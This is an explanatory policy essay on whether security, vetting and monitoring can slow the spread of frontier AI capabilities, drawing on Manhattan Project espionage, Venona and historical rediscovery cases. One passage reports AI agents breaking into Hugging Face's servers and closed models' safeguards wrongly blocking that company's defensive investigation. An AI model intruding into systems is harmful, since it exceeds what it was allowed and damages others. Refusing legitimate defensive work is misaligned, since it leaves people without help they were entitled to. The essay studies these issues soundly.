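# Whether internal security and monitoring can contain the spread of advanced AI capabilities

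## What would have to be contained, and what counts as success?

In AI policy, containment means keeping a capability from those not meant to have it. A capability is something a model can do, such as finding exploitable flaws in software. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers contain capabilities by guarding their files, vetting their staff and turning away some customers. Governments do so by restricting chip sales or watching for forbidden research.

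Some of the motive for containment is commercial. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars, and no firm wants to hand that to a competitor. The rest is fear of misuse. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy analyst Helen Toner sets out the usual argument that AI keeps improving at coding and science, and at some point this will make it much easier to attack a power grid or engineer a pathogen. On this argument, enough people would try, and present defences would not reliably stop them, so governments must prevent wide access to such models. Toner accepts all of this except the conclusion. She objects that the cost of matching any given level of AI performance collapses within a few years, so barring access permanently is the wrong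 goal.

### What a capability is made of

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, names three main inputs to modern AI: compute, data and algorithms. Skilled people combine them to produce a set of model weights. The inputs, the people and the weights differ greatly in how easily they move.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights file and suitable chips can run the model. An earlier RAND study, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), calls them the "crown jewels" of a developer's work because they are the product of its spending on data, algorithms and compute. Copying the file costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. The defender does have one advantage, because the weights can be kept on a small number of central, guarded servers.

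Algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build, are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads rather than held in one central place. Some take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement, while others fit into a few sentences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. Experts at their workshop thought that something as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Such insights are very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, algorithmic progress halved the compute needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months.

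Compute means either the chips that train and run AI or the number of calculations they perform, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is much more like ordinary property. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes chips, in economists' terms, as excludable, since the holder can disconnect everyone else, and rival, since two parties cannot use the same computing power at once. Hackers may run their own work on someone else's chips, but the owner can cut off their access once they are noticed. According to Bengio and colleagues, a frontier model also needs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months.

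Data falls somewhere in between. Much of the raw material comes from the open internet, so there is little to hide. A thief can copy a cleaned and curated dataset like any other file, and once its owner publishes it, they have practically no control over its spread.

People differ from the other ingredients because nobody can copy them and they move by choice. They carry tacit knowledge, which is skill gained by practice that documents do not fully convey. This makes containment harder when an engineer changes employer, since the engineer takes more than any stolen document holds, but it also helps because a thief who has only the document may be unable to use it.

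### Five routes out

*Theft of weights* gives the thief an exact, working copy at once. The thief may be an outside hacker or an insider who steals or leaks the weights using legitimate access. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025, but there has since been a partial one. The Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026) writes in *警惕AI資安風險* that the US start-up Fireworks AI confirmed in November 2026 unauthorised access to some customers' datasets and to incomplete model weights. One of the intrusions came through a breach at an outside cloud provider the day before. Incomplete weights are not a working model, and 林 names no frontier model among the losses, so the case is better evidence of how an intruder gets in than of a capability having escaped.

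*Leaked know-how* takes effect more slowly. A stolen training method is useful only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to carry it out, though a thief who lacks them can sell it to someone who has them. The recipient gains the ability to build models, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that this can be worth more than any single model, because one good method improves every model its owner trains afterwards.

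*Copying through a model's outputs* requires no break-in. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other model's abilities. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a state-of-the-art system. The method cannot advance the frontier because it needs a stronger model to imitate, but it can spread abilities even from models whose weights stay secret. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) treats this as a security problem and warns that Chinese models able to replicate the cyber skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would make intrusions into US infrastructure faster and harder to detect. This warning concerns the consequences of successful copying and leaves open how much of those skills distillation would transfer.

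In *independent rediscovery*, another team reaches the same capability through its own work, without taking anything from the first developer. The time between one developer reaching a capability and another matching it is the lag. Falling costs help the followers. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, it falls to an eighth in two years. More and more actors can then afford to reproduce a given model, which *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) calls the "access effect".

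*Deliberate release* makes the others unnecessary. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is a recent example. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Moonshot concedes that the model trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI but claims frontier-level performance in some categories. Nobody can undo such a release. Hosting sites can take the file down, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded it keeps it.

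Each route has its own countermeasures.

| Route | What the recipient gets | Measures meant to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | An exact copy, usable at once | Internal security: few copies, access limits, logging, vetting |
| Leaked know-how | A method that still needs compute, data and engineers | Compartmentalisation, vetting, restraint in publishing |
| Copying through outputs | A partial imitation | Restricted release, monitoring of customers |
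| Independent rediscovery | A separate model of similar ability | Limits on chips and chip-making equipment, inspection of data centres, oversight of research |
| Deliberate release | An exact copy for anybody | Self-limitation by developers, laws against some releases |

Internal security covers the measures inside an organisation against theft and leaks. RAND grades these measures for model weights on a scale from security level 1 (SL1), which stops amateurs, to SL5, which plausibly stops the top operations of the strongest states. Compartmentalisation gives people only the information they need for their task. Monitoring means watching customers, staff, chips, sites or research for signs of forbidden activity. In a restricted release, a developer gives a model only to selected users. Self-limitation means that a state or developer chooses not to build something it could build, or to delay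 it.

The measures differ in how ready they are for use. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates restricted access and limits on open release as facing no technological hurdle. It gives a middling grade to protecting weights and algorithmic secrets, and a low one to more exotic ideas, such as models that run only on particular hardware. The grades cover only technology, and a law against open release would still need a legislature willing to pass it.

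### Keeping a secret and stopping everyone else

"Nonproliferation" can mean keeping a particular developer's secret or stopping everyone else from building the same thing. Guarded servers and discreet employees help with the first aim but do almost nothing for the second, because a competitor that never sees the secret can still work it out. Secrecy may be enough for a company that wants to protect its lead, but it won't satisfy a government that fears the capability no matter who has it.

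The second aim calls for much more extensive measures. Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are interested in a worldwide halt to dangerous AI development, and they list measures such as tracking chip shipments, inspecting chip factories and following the movements of key researchers. The list also includes secrecy, since leaked weights or methods could defeat a halt, but every plan they examine depends on substantial control over compute.

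Nuclear nonproliferation is the usual precedent. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* says that it took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and that it was at least somewhat enforceable because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Toner asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under suspicion for the traces in the soil. She thinks AI is like this, because a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a gaming chip only a couple of years later.

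The second aim is therefore two aims. Toner distinguishes frontier targets, which concern the best models at the moment, from fixed-capability targets, which concern one level of ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid. Export controls on chips may limit how many players can build a frontier cluster, which can contain hundreds of thousands of processors. But they are useless against someone with eight processors in a basement, and misuse by terrorists is a fixed-capability problem. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as more developers build advanced AI, and that trying to control it blocks good uses along with bad ones.

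People who argue for containment do not always say which aim they mean. Toner finds that some who publicly imply they want an indefinite ban say, when she presses them, that they want something more modest: to delay open releases by a year or two, to stop China from stealing US frontier models, or to give defenders time to adapt.

### Success as delay

If the cost of acquiring advanced AI capabilities keeps falling, no measure on the list will work forever, so it makes sense to judge each one by how long it delays their spread. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) reaches this view using an economic model in which actors weigh a capability's value against the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth acquiring, so a control can become less effective even if the policy stays the same. Export controls and cloud access rules raise the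 cost, but this limits the spread only temporarily.

A simple calculation shows how the routes combine. Suppose that each route delivers the capability to some outsider at a constant yearly rate r, and that the routes are independent. The chance that a given route has delivered nothing after t years is e^(−rt). Containment holds only while every route has failed, so the chances multiply, and multiplying them means adding the rates:

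P(still contained after t years) = e^(−(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …)t)

Setting this to one half gives the median time to spread:

t = ln 2 / (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …), where ln 2 ≈ 0.693

The following annual rates are invented for illustration: 0.2 for theft, 0.7 for leaked know-how, 0.7 for copying through outputs, 1.5 for rediscovery, and zero for deliberate release, assuming the developer has decided against it. A rate of 0.2 means an 18% chance within a year if that route were the only one; 0.7 means about 50%, and 1.5 about 78%. The rates add up to 3.1, which gives a median of about 2.7 months. Perfect protection against theft lowers the sum to 2.9 and raises the median to about 2.9 months, a gain of less than a week. If the developer also stopped every leak and all copying, the median would still be only about 5.5 months because of rediscovery.

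The gain from stopping theft is small because the other rates are high. If leaks, copying and rediscovery each ran at 0.1, as they might for a capability that few others know how to pursue, the median would be about 17 months with theft at 0.2. Perfect protection against theft would raise it to about 28 months. Security against theft therefore delays the spread of a capability much more when nobody else is close to it than when several rivals are.

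The formula wrongly treats the routes as independent and their rates as constant. Access to weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, and a leaked method can shorten another team's search, so a theft that yields no working model may still speed up rediscovery. Lax vetting would raise the rates of theft and leaks together. Rediscovery gets cheaper every year, so its rate changes over time. The formula also ignores the time needed to turn leaked methods into a trained model.

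More seriously, the formula ignores differences between escapes. A thief gets an exact copy of the model and can remove its safeguards. A developer who rediscovers the capability may build a model that is weaker or stronger in the respect that matters, and may be as cautious as the first company. If theft tends to give the capability to more dangerous people, its share of the total rate (6% in the example) understates its share of the danger.

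### What a few months are worth

Three months is a useful amount of time for some kinds of defence, though it would look like failure to anyone who hoped for permanent control. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) compares holding back a dangerous model to what security researchers do when they find a flaw in a program. They keep quiet until the vendor has a repair ready, so the flaw should matter less when it eventually becomes public.

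Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer", the limited time in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. During it, software firms can build the newest models into defensive tools, and operators of power grids and hospitals can rework their security. Some of her examples would take more than a few months. Vaccines that work against many pathogens take far longer than a software patch, and she allows that overhauling the security of critical infrastructure may prove extremely hard. But a good forecast of a capability can lengthen the buffer by letting the work begin sooner. Sytsma would use the time to focus on whatever else an attacker needs to cause harm with a model, since those inputs may stay scarce after the models are widely available.

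Defenders also need to be able to use the models in the meantime. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing in part that defenders need models comparable to those of their attackers. Several signatories have a financial interest because they sell the chips or cloud capacity on which such models run, but CBS News reports a case that supports their argument. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models. The models' safeguards wrongly classified the work as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face turned to open-weight models to help with the investigation.

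## How well did past secret weapons programmes keep their knowledge?

The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is the best-documented attempt to keep a technical capability from everyone else. It tested its first bomb in July 1945. The Soviet Union had spies inside the project for much of its life, but still took four more years, until August 1949, to test a bomb of much the same design. Historians disagree about how much longer the Soviets would have needed without the spies.

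### Guarding the project

At its peak in 1944, the Manhattan Project employed well over 100,000 people. Most of them built or ran the factories at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, and at Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium. A much smaller number designed the bomb at Los Alamos in New Mexico.

Atomic scientists kept their own work secret before the army took over. After the discovery of plutonium in December 1940, Glenn Seaborg's group in California sent two letters about it to the *Physical Review*, but the details were not published until after the war (Inference, 2021). *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, in Physics Today, summarises Alex Wellerstein's account in *Restricted Data*, his history of American nuclear secrecy, of how the scientists' self-censorship rapidly gave way to formal secrecy and strict compartmentalisation.

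General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted compartmentalisation throughout, though it suited factories better than laboratories. Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* explains that Los Alamos was created because of a fear that information would leak too easily from universities, yet even there the director, Robert Oppenheimer, looked for a middle ground between Groves's rule and free exchange. He set out his policy in a June 1943 memo. The scientists disliked compartmentalisation, and according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy*, Oppenheimer insisted on a weekly scientific colloquium.

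The other measures were more conventional. Guards checked passes, billboards warned workers not to repeat outside what they had heard at work, and the army ran a large campaign against "loose talk". Censors read the mail at Los Alamos, and counter-intelligence agents followed some of the scientists, including Oppenheimer.

Vetting was much weaker than this suggests. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, arrived with the British mission. The British certified that he could be trusted, and the Americans accepted this without further inquiry, according to the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951). David Greenglass, an army machinist, had joined the Young Communist League in 1938 and still became foreman of a machine shop at Los Alamos. Checks at the gate also failed at least once, when another employee, Sanford Simons, left after the war with a small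 sample of plutonium as a souvenir.

### What the spies passed on

Fuchs did the most damage. In 1944 he worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, which enriches uranium by pushing it as a gas through porous barriers. He was one of three Britons with full access to that work. The United States had built three uranium plants, each using a different process, because nobody knew which would work best, and after the war it relied almost entirely on diffusion. Fuchs's reports could therefore help the Soviets with diffusion and spare them the cost of the other two methods.

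The Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs worked at Los Alamos from August 1944 to June 1946. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, describes what Moscow learned from him. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to measure, so they did not know that it has a high rate of spontaneous fission, in which atoms split without being struck. This rules out the simplest bomb design, which fires one piece of material into another, because the chain reaction starts too early and blows the pieces apart. Implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides, avoids this. Fuchs reported the problem and seems also to have supplied a detailed description of the implosion bomb. Yulii Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, copied the American design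 because they were under pressure to work quickly.

Greenglass arrived at Los Alamos in the summer of 1944 and worked on moulds for the explosive lenses, the shaped charges that focus the blast inward. Before he left the army in 1946, he gave sketches and written descriptions of this work to a courier, Harry Gold, and he later testified that he had also handed over a diagram of the bomb. He also supplied a list of colleagues who might be willing to spy. Theodore Hall, a physicist who was 19 when he started, told the Soviets about implosion independently of Fuchs, so Moscow could compare accounts from people who did not know of each other.

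Compartmentalisation failed for different reasons with Greenglass and Fuchs. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy found that Greenglass learned far more than his duties required, which was a failure of enforcement. Better enforcement would have made little difference with Fuchs, because his job was theoretical work on the same processes and weapons whose secrets he betrayed. If he had been told only what he needed for that work, he would still have known most of those secrets.

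### How the spies came to light

Soviet intelligence officers in the United States reported to Moscow by telegram, and the US government kept copies. The US Army began work on the messages in February 1943 in a programme later called Venona. The officers had turned words into numbers with a codebook, then added random numbers from a one-time pad, a set of pages that only the sender and receiver had. Nobody can break such a cipher if the sender uses each page only once, but the Soviet manufacturer had duplicated some pages.

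Suppose that two coded messages, m₁ and m₂, were enciphered with the same random numbers k. The interceptor holds c₁ = m₁ + k and c₂ = m₂ + k, and subtracting one from the other removes k:

c₁ − c₂ = m₁ − m₂

The remainder has the patterns of language, so with enough patience an analyst can separate the two messages. The codebreakers then had to reconstruct the codebook. According to the National Security Agency's *Venona Story* (2019), 49% of the messages from the New York office to Moscow were readable for 1944, 15% for 1943 and 1.8% for 1942.

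In December 1946 the linguist Meredith Gardner read part of a two-year-old message that listed leading scientists on the Manhattan Project. Identifying the spies took longer because the messages used cover names. The FBI worked out that "Charles" and "Rest" were both Fuchs only in the summer of 1949, at about the time of the Soviet test. British authorities arrested Fuchs early in 1950. His description led the FBI to Gold, and Gold's information led to Greenglass. Venona also exposed Hall, but he never stood trial. According to OSTI's *The Venona Intercepts*, a history published by the US Department of Energy, this was because there was too little other evidence against him and the government would not reveal the codebreaking in court.

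The monitoring found spies, but only after the Soviets had used their information. It also left gaps, so any count of the project's spies is a minimum. The congressional committee's 1951 account of known atomic spies lists neither Hall nor Oscar Seborer. The historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified Seborer as a spy only about 70 years later, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

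### How much time espionage saved

Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet atomic bomb programme range from months to about two years. In 1951 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy put it at 18 months or more. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) reports Holloway's view that the stolen secrets saved the Soviets months or even years. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years. If espionage saved 18 months, perfect security would have lengthened the Soviet lag behind the United States from four years to about five and a half.

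The committee's staff based its figure on an analogy with the American project, which they reasoned would have been at least 18 months further ahead if it had known early in the war what the Soviets knew by the end of 1945. The staff had a fair idea of what Fuchs could have told Moscow, but could not see how Soviet laboratories used it. Russian archives and interviews, which became available only around the end of the Cold War, made the account more complicated.

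Historians disagree about how much espionage helped the Soviet bomb programme, partly because they have to guess how the Soviets would have fared without it. Spies would have saved them less time if their own physicists were already capable. A RAND study described in Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* judged Soviet nuclear physics in 1940 to be as advanced as any in the world. Holloway thinks the Soviets could have built a bomb without the intelligence, though more slowly.

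Materials are another reason. In August 1945 the Soviet leadership did not know where its uranium would come from. Khariton and a colleague found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov reckoned that this alone saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. No spy at Los Alamos could supply that. A bomb needs both a working design and enough plutonium, so if the two efforts run side by side, the slower one sets the date:

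time to first bomb = max(time to design it, time to make the material)

Suppose, for illustration, that a country working unaided would need five years to design a bomb and four years, at the same time, to produce the plutonium. Stolen plans that cut the design work to three years would bring the bomb forward by only one year, because the builders would still have to wait for the plutonium. The Soviet case was more complicated, since spies also helped with the plutonium, but the example shows how two historians can agree on what was stolen and disagree on how much time it saved.

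It is also hard to tell how widely the Soviets used the intelligence they had. The British MAUD report, which concluded that a bomb was feasible with about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium, reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it. The Germans were advancing on the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief, suspected a trap. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a set of reading notes on Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, relays a Soviet physicist's recollection that the safes held about 10,000 pages of reports after the war. Few people could read them, and secrecy of this kind protects spies but makes their reports less useful. Kurchatov kept the source secret even from most of his own scientists. Many of them believed that another Soviet group was working on the same problem, and he gained a reputation for remarkable intuition.

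Building the bomb was still hard for the Soviets, even with the stolen plans. Kurchatov at first promised bombs for 1947, but the date slipped by two years. Problems shut the first plutonium production reactor for a year. The Soviets had no highly enriched uranium until 1951, although Fuchs had worked on the diffusion process in 1944 and sent them extensive data on it.

### Existence, feasibility and method

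The Manhattan Project kept three secrets for different lengths of time: that the programme existed, that an atomic bomb was possible, and how to make one.

The Manhattan Project stayed hidden from the general public until the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. But Soviet intelligence first heard of Anglo-American talk of a bomb programme in September 1941, according to OSTI, almost a year before the army set up the Manhattan Engineer District. Censorship also provided a clue, because in 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

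Scientists could work out partly from open science whether a bomb was feasible. In 1940 Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in England, published a paper on calculating a critical mass, the amount of material needed to sustain a chain reaction, though he wondered whether he should. He and Otto Frisch then used it in a secret memorandum which showed that a bomb needed kilograms of enriched uranium, not tons. In Leningrad, Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich used the same paper and arrived at ten kilograms, close to the British figure. The German project never reached a clear answer. Its leading scientists were interned in an English country house when they heard about Hiroshima on the six o'clock news. Werner Heisenberg did not believe it was an atomic bomb, but by nine o'clock he and his colleagues accepted that it was.

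Hiroshima showed every government that an atomic bomb would work. It expanded the Soviet programme more than four years of stolen documents had. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria were asking for 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that made the bomb the state's highest priority, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the programme in some way, many of them mining uranium.

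Something similar happened with the hydrogen bomb. Soviet physicists recommended going ahead with one in the summer of 1949, but Beria was busy with the coming atomic test and did nothing. He asked for draft decrees as soon as the press reported, at the start of February 1950, that President Truman had decided to build the weapon. Stalin signed them that month.

The method for building the atomic bomb stayed secret longest. Within a week of Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official history by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. It described the physics and named the routes to enriched uranium and plutonium, so readers learned which approaches had worked, but it left out the bomb's design and most of the industrial detail. Congress kept those secret through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification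 of Information*, continued the wartime controls and created a legal category, Restricted Data, for the information they covered. This secrecy did not protect the method forever. In the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, physicists new to weapons work designed a bomb from public sources, and gas centrifuges later gave more states a way to enrich uranium. But secrecy about the method still delayed other countries well after they knew a bomb could be built.

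Groves had also tried to delay the Soviets by cornering the supply of ore. In December 1945 he claimed that the United States controlled some 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. The Soviets then looked harder, found large deposits in their zone of Germany, and eventually had all they needed.

When an AI developer announces a new model, competitors immediately learn that the result is possible and worth money, however well the developer protects its weights and methods.

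### Secrets that held better

The Soviet bomb project was at least as big as the American one and leaked far less. Americans knew the Soviets were working on a bomb, but the August 1949 test shocked them. Khariton's role as head of the weapons laboratory remained unknown until the 1980s. Until the very end of the Soviet period, many of the project's own scientists did not know how much of their work had started from American documents.

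Fear helps explain how the Soviet nuclear project kept its secrets. Each plant had a secret police official who acted as a deputy director and watched the staff, and colleagues sent in letters denouncing one another. At a banquet, one such official told Khariton how many letters he had received denouncing him. Few people were in a position to steal anything, either. OSTI states that hundreds of Americans gave secret information to the Soviet Union during the war, while the American and British secret services had no agents in Moscow. Soviet security might look less impressive if the project had faced an opponent with thousands of sympathisers in Soviet universities and factories. The later Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden under similar conditions. No police force could conceal the first Soviet nuclear test, however, and American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from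 it within a week.

Venona, the US programme to decrypt Soviet messages, is an example of long-kept secrecy in a democracy. Rumours reached journalists and historians in the 1980s, but the US government did not confirm the programme until 1995, more than half a century after it began. The secret was easier to keep because few people knew of it and there was no weapon to test or use. Even the CIA was not officially briefed until 1953. Officials also let the Soviet spy Theodore Hall go free rather than expose the programme.

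Yet the Soviet government, Venona's target, found out about it early. The courier Elizabeth Bentley told the FBI in 1945 that Soviet intelligence had learned something of the effort the year before. Bill Weisband, a Soviet agent, worked in the Russian section of the codebreaking centre from 1945. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who spied for Moscow, received summaries of the decrypts from 1949 as part of his job. The decrypts were still useful after that, because the Soviets could not take back telegrams they had already sent. A bomb design, by contrast, has no value as a secret from a rival who already has the drawings.

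### The odds of exposure

The physicist David Robert Grimes built a model of how long a large group can keep a secret. He wanted to test conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings, but the same arithmetic applies to a weapons programme. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, assumes that N people know the secret, that each has the same small chance p of exposing it in any year, whether deliberately or by accident, and that one leak is enough. For a constant N, the chance of exposure by year t is:

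L(t) = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

The term (1 − p)^N is the chance that nobody talks in a given year. One minus that is the chance that somebody does, which the formula treats as a yearly rate of failure.

Grimes estimated p from three exposed secrets, assuming in each case that the chance of exposure had reached 50% by the time the secret came out. The first was PRISM, the US surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed. At most 30,000 people knew about it, and it stayed secret for about six years, which gives p = 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, or about four in a million per person per year.

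For a programme of 100,000 people lasting three years, roughly the size and length of the Manhattan Project, (1 − p)^N is 0.664. The yearly rate is therefore 0.336, which adds up to 1.007 over three years and gives about a 63% chance of exposure. For 5,000 people over five years, the yearly rate is 0.020 and the chance of exposure is just under 10%.

The Manhattan Project did stay out of public view, which was somewhat lucky by the first calculation. But N includes only people who know the secret, so compartmentalisation works in this model by reducing N. Most workers at Oak Ridge did not know what they were making. If 5,000 people knew, the three-year chance of exposure drops to about 6%.

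These percentages are much less precise than they look. The other two cases were the Tuskegee experiment, in which US health officials withheld treatment from men with syphilis, and a scandal over faulty forensic work at the FBI. Tuskegee gives almost the same p as PRISM, but the FBI case gives a p 60 times higher, which raises the chance of exposure for 5,000 people over five years from 10% to 97%. Grimes deliberately used the lowest p, to assume that conspirators are good at keeping secrets.

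All three cases are also secrets that came out. Grimes concedes that this may bias p upwards, though he thinks his other assumptions more than make up for it. The philosopher Kurtis Hagen is not persuaded, and points out in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that it is difficult to know how many conspiracies succeed. An undiscovered secret cannot enter the sample, so we cannot tell from the data how typical the exposed ones are.

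The mathematics drew complaints as well. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), the economist Richard Tol and others called the equations flawed. A visible problem arises when N changes over time. The original formula multiplies t by the current year's rate, so as conspirators die the chance that the secret has *already* come out goes down, which is impossible. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper by Grimes, adds up the rate over all the years instead:

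L(t) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ (1 − (1 − p)^N(s)) ds)

The two versions agree when N is constant, so the worked figures still hold. But in both, the yearly rate can never exceed one, which oddly gives even a secret shared by a hundred million people a 37% chance of lasting a year.

It is also doubtful that everyone has the same probability, p, of leaking. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* draws on the philosopher Charles Pigden's notion of "defectibility", the idea that people are more likely to talk when they have much to gain and little to lose. For example, a physicist who believed he was racing Hitler had little reason to talk to a newspaper, while one who believed that no country should hold the bomb alone had a reason to talk to the Soviets.

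This last distinction matters most for containment, because Grimes counts a secret as lost only when it becomes public. Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass and Seborer made nothing public, so their spying would not count. Four spies among 5,000 knowledgeable people over three years is a rate of about 270 per million people per year, some 65 times the rate Grimes used for public exposure. The comparison is rough, because the 5,000 is a guess and the four is a minimum. Unlike a whistleblower, who wants the story to come out, a spy and his employer both want it kept secret, and Seborer's spying stayed secret for 70 years.

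## How soon do others reach a secret capability by their own work?

The Soviet Union's four-year lag behind the Manhattan Project is poor evidence of how long unaided work takes, because Soviet physicists used stolen documents as a guide. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, which designed American nuclear weapons, set up an experiment to test what physicists could do without such help.

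### Rediscovery without spies

In the Nth Country Experiment, Livermore asked physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a militarily useful nuclear explosive. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work in May 1964, and Robert Selden later took Pipkorn's place. They could read only the open literature. They decided that a gun-type bomb would be too easy and chose plutonium implosion. When they needed an experiment, they described it in writing, and experienced weapons designers worked out what the result would have been and sent it back.

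The physicists finished in April 1967, after about three person-years of work, and the laboratory's experts judged the design credible. The government censored much of the released summary, so outsiders cannot check how good the design was. The physicists also had advantages that a real newcomer would lack. They never had to make or machine plutonium, and their experiments were hypothetical, so none failed because of a bad detonator. They also knew from the start that implosion worked. The experiment shows that secrecy could not keep a bomb design from a few capable people for long once they knew a bomb was possible. It does not show how long they would have needed to build one.

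In cryptography, researchers rediscovered a secret method without knowing that anyone had found it before them. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages had to share a secret key beforehand. In an internal paper of January 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed that it was possible in principle for the recipient to publish one key for locking messages and keep another private for unlocking them, but he had no practical method. Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician at GCHQ, found one in a single evening in November 1973, after a colleague described the problem to him. Malcolm Williamson, another colleague, soon found a related way to agree on a key over an open line.

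Cocks's method relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. In the form now in use, the recipient multiplies two secret primes, say 3 and 11, and publishes the product, 33, along with an exponent, 3. To send the number 4, anyone can compute 4³ = 64, divide by 33 and send the remainder, 31. The recipient knows the primes and can use them to work out the unlocking exponent, 7. Dividing 31⁷ by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original number. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, an eavesdropper who sees only their product has no known quick way to find the unlocking exponent on an ordinary computer.

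GCHQ kept all this inside government. But Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the general idea and the key-agreement method in November 1976, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at MIT, had the factoring method, now known as RSA, by April 1977. GCHQ's staff kept the secret for 27 years, until the agency published its own account in December 1997, but outsiders had the idea in under seven years and Cocks's method in under three and a half.

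Some mathematical secrets last longer. IBM's cipher designers knew by 1974 about differential cryptanalysis, which attacks a cipher by comparing how it encrypts pairs of similar messages. They kept it secret after talking to the US National Security Agency (NSA), and Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique only around 1990. The secret probably lasted so long largely because few academics worked on ciphers in the 1970s.

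Both of these secrets were ideas, so gas centrifuges are a better test of hardware. They enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas so that the heavier atoms drift outwards, and a plant can be small enough to hide in an ordinary building. Scott Kemp reviewed the history of national centrifuge programmes in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (International Security, 2014) and found that most of those that succeeded did so without foreign help. The famous exceptions are Pakistan, where A. Q. Khan brought home designs from the Netherlands, and the countries to which his network later sold the technology. Kemp argues that, because of these cases, governments wrongly treat theft and smuggling as the normal route and rely too heavily on supply controls.

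Later programmes that built centrifuges "without foreign help" could still start from the reports of the engineer Gernot Zippe. Zippe had worked on centrifuges as a captive in the Soviet Union, and after his release he rebuilt the machine from memory at the University of Virginia between 1958 and 1960. His reports on it circulated openly before the US government thought to classify such work. Historians are also more likely to know about a programme that produced a working machine than about one that failed quietly, so success may look more common than it was.

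### Why copying can still be hard

Libya bought centrifuge designs and thousands of components from Khan's network and still had not enriched any uranium when it gave up its programme in 2003. It had too few people who could turn the parts into a working plant.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995) built a general argument on this kind of difficulty in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They interviewed American weapons designers and compared their recollections with the history of the early nuclear programmes. The designers said their work depends on judgement, because computer models of an explosion leave things out and a designer has to know when to trust them. They said newcomers learn this over years from older colleagues and from tests. The history supports this account. British physicists had worked at Los Alamos, yet Britain needed more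 than five years between deciding to build a bomb in January 1947 and testing one in October 1952.

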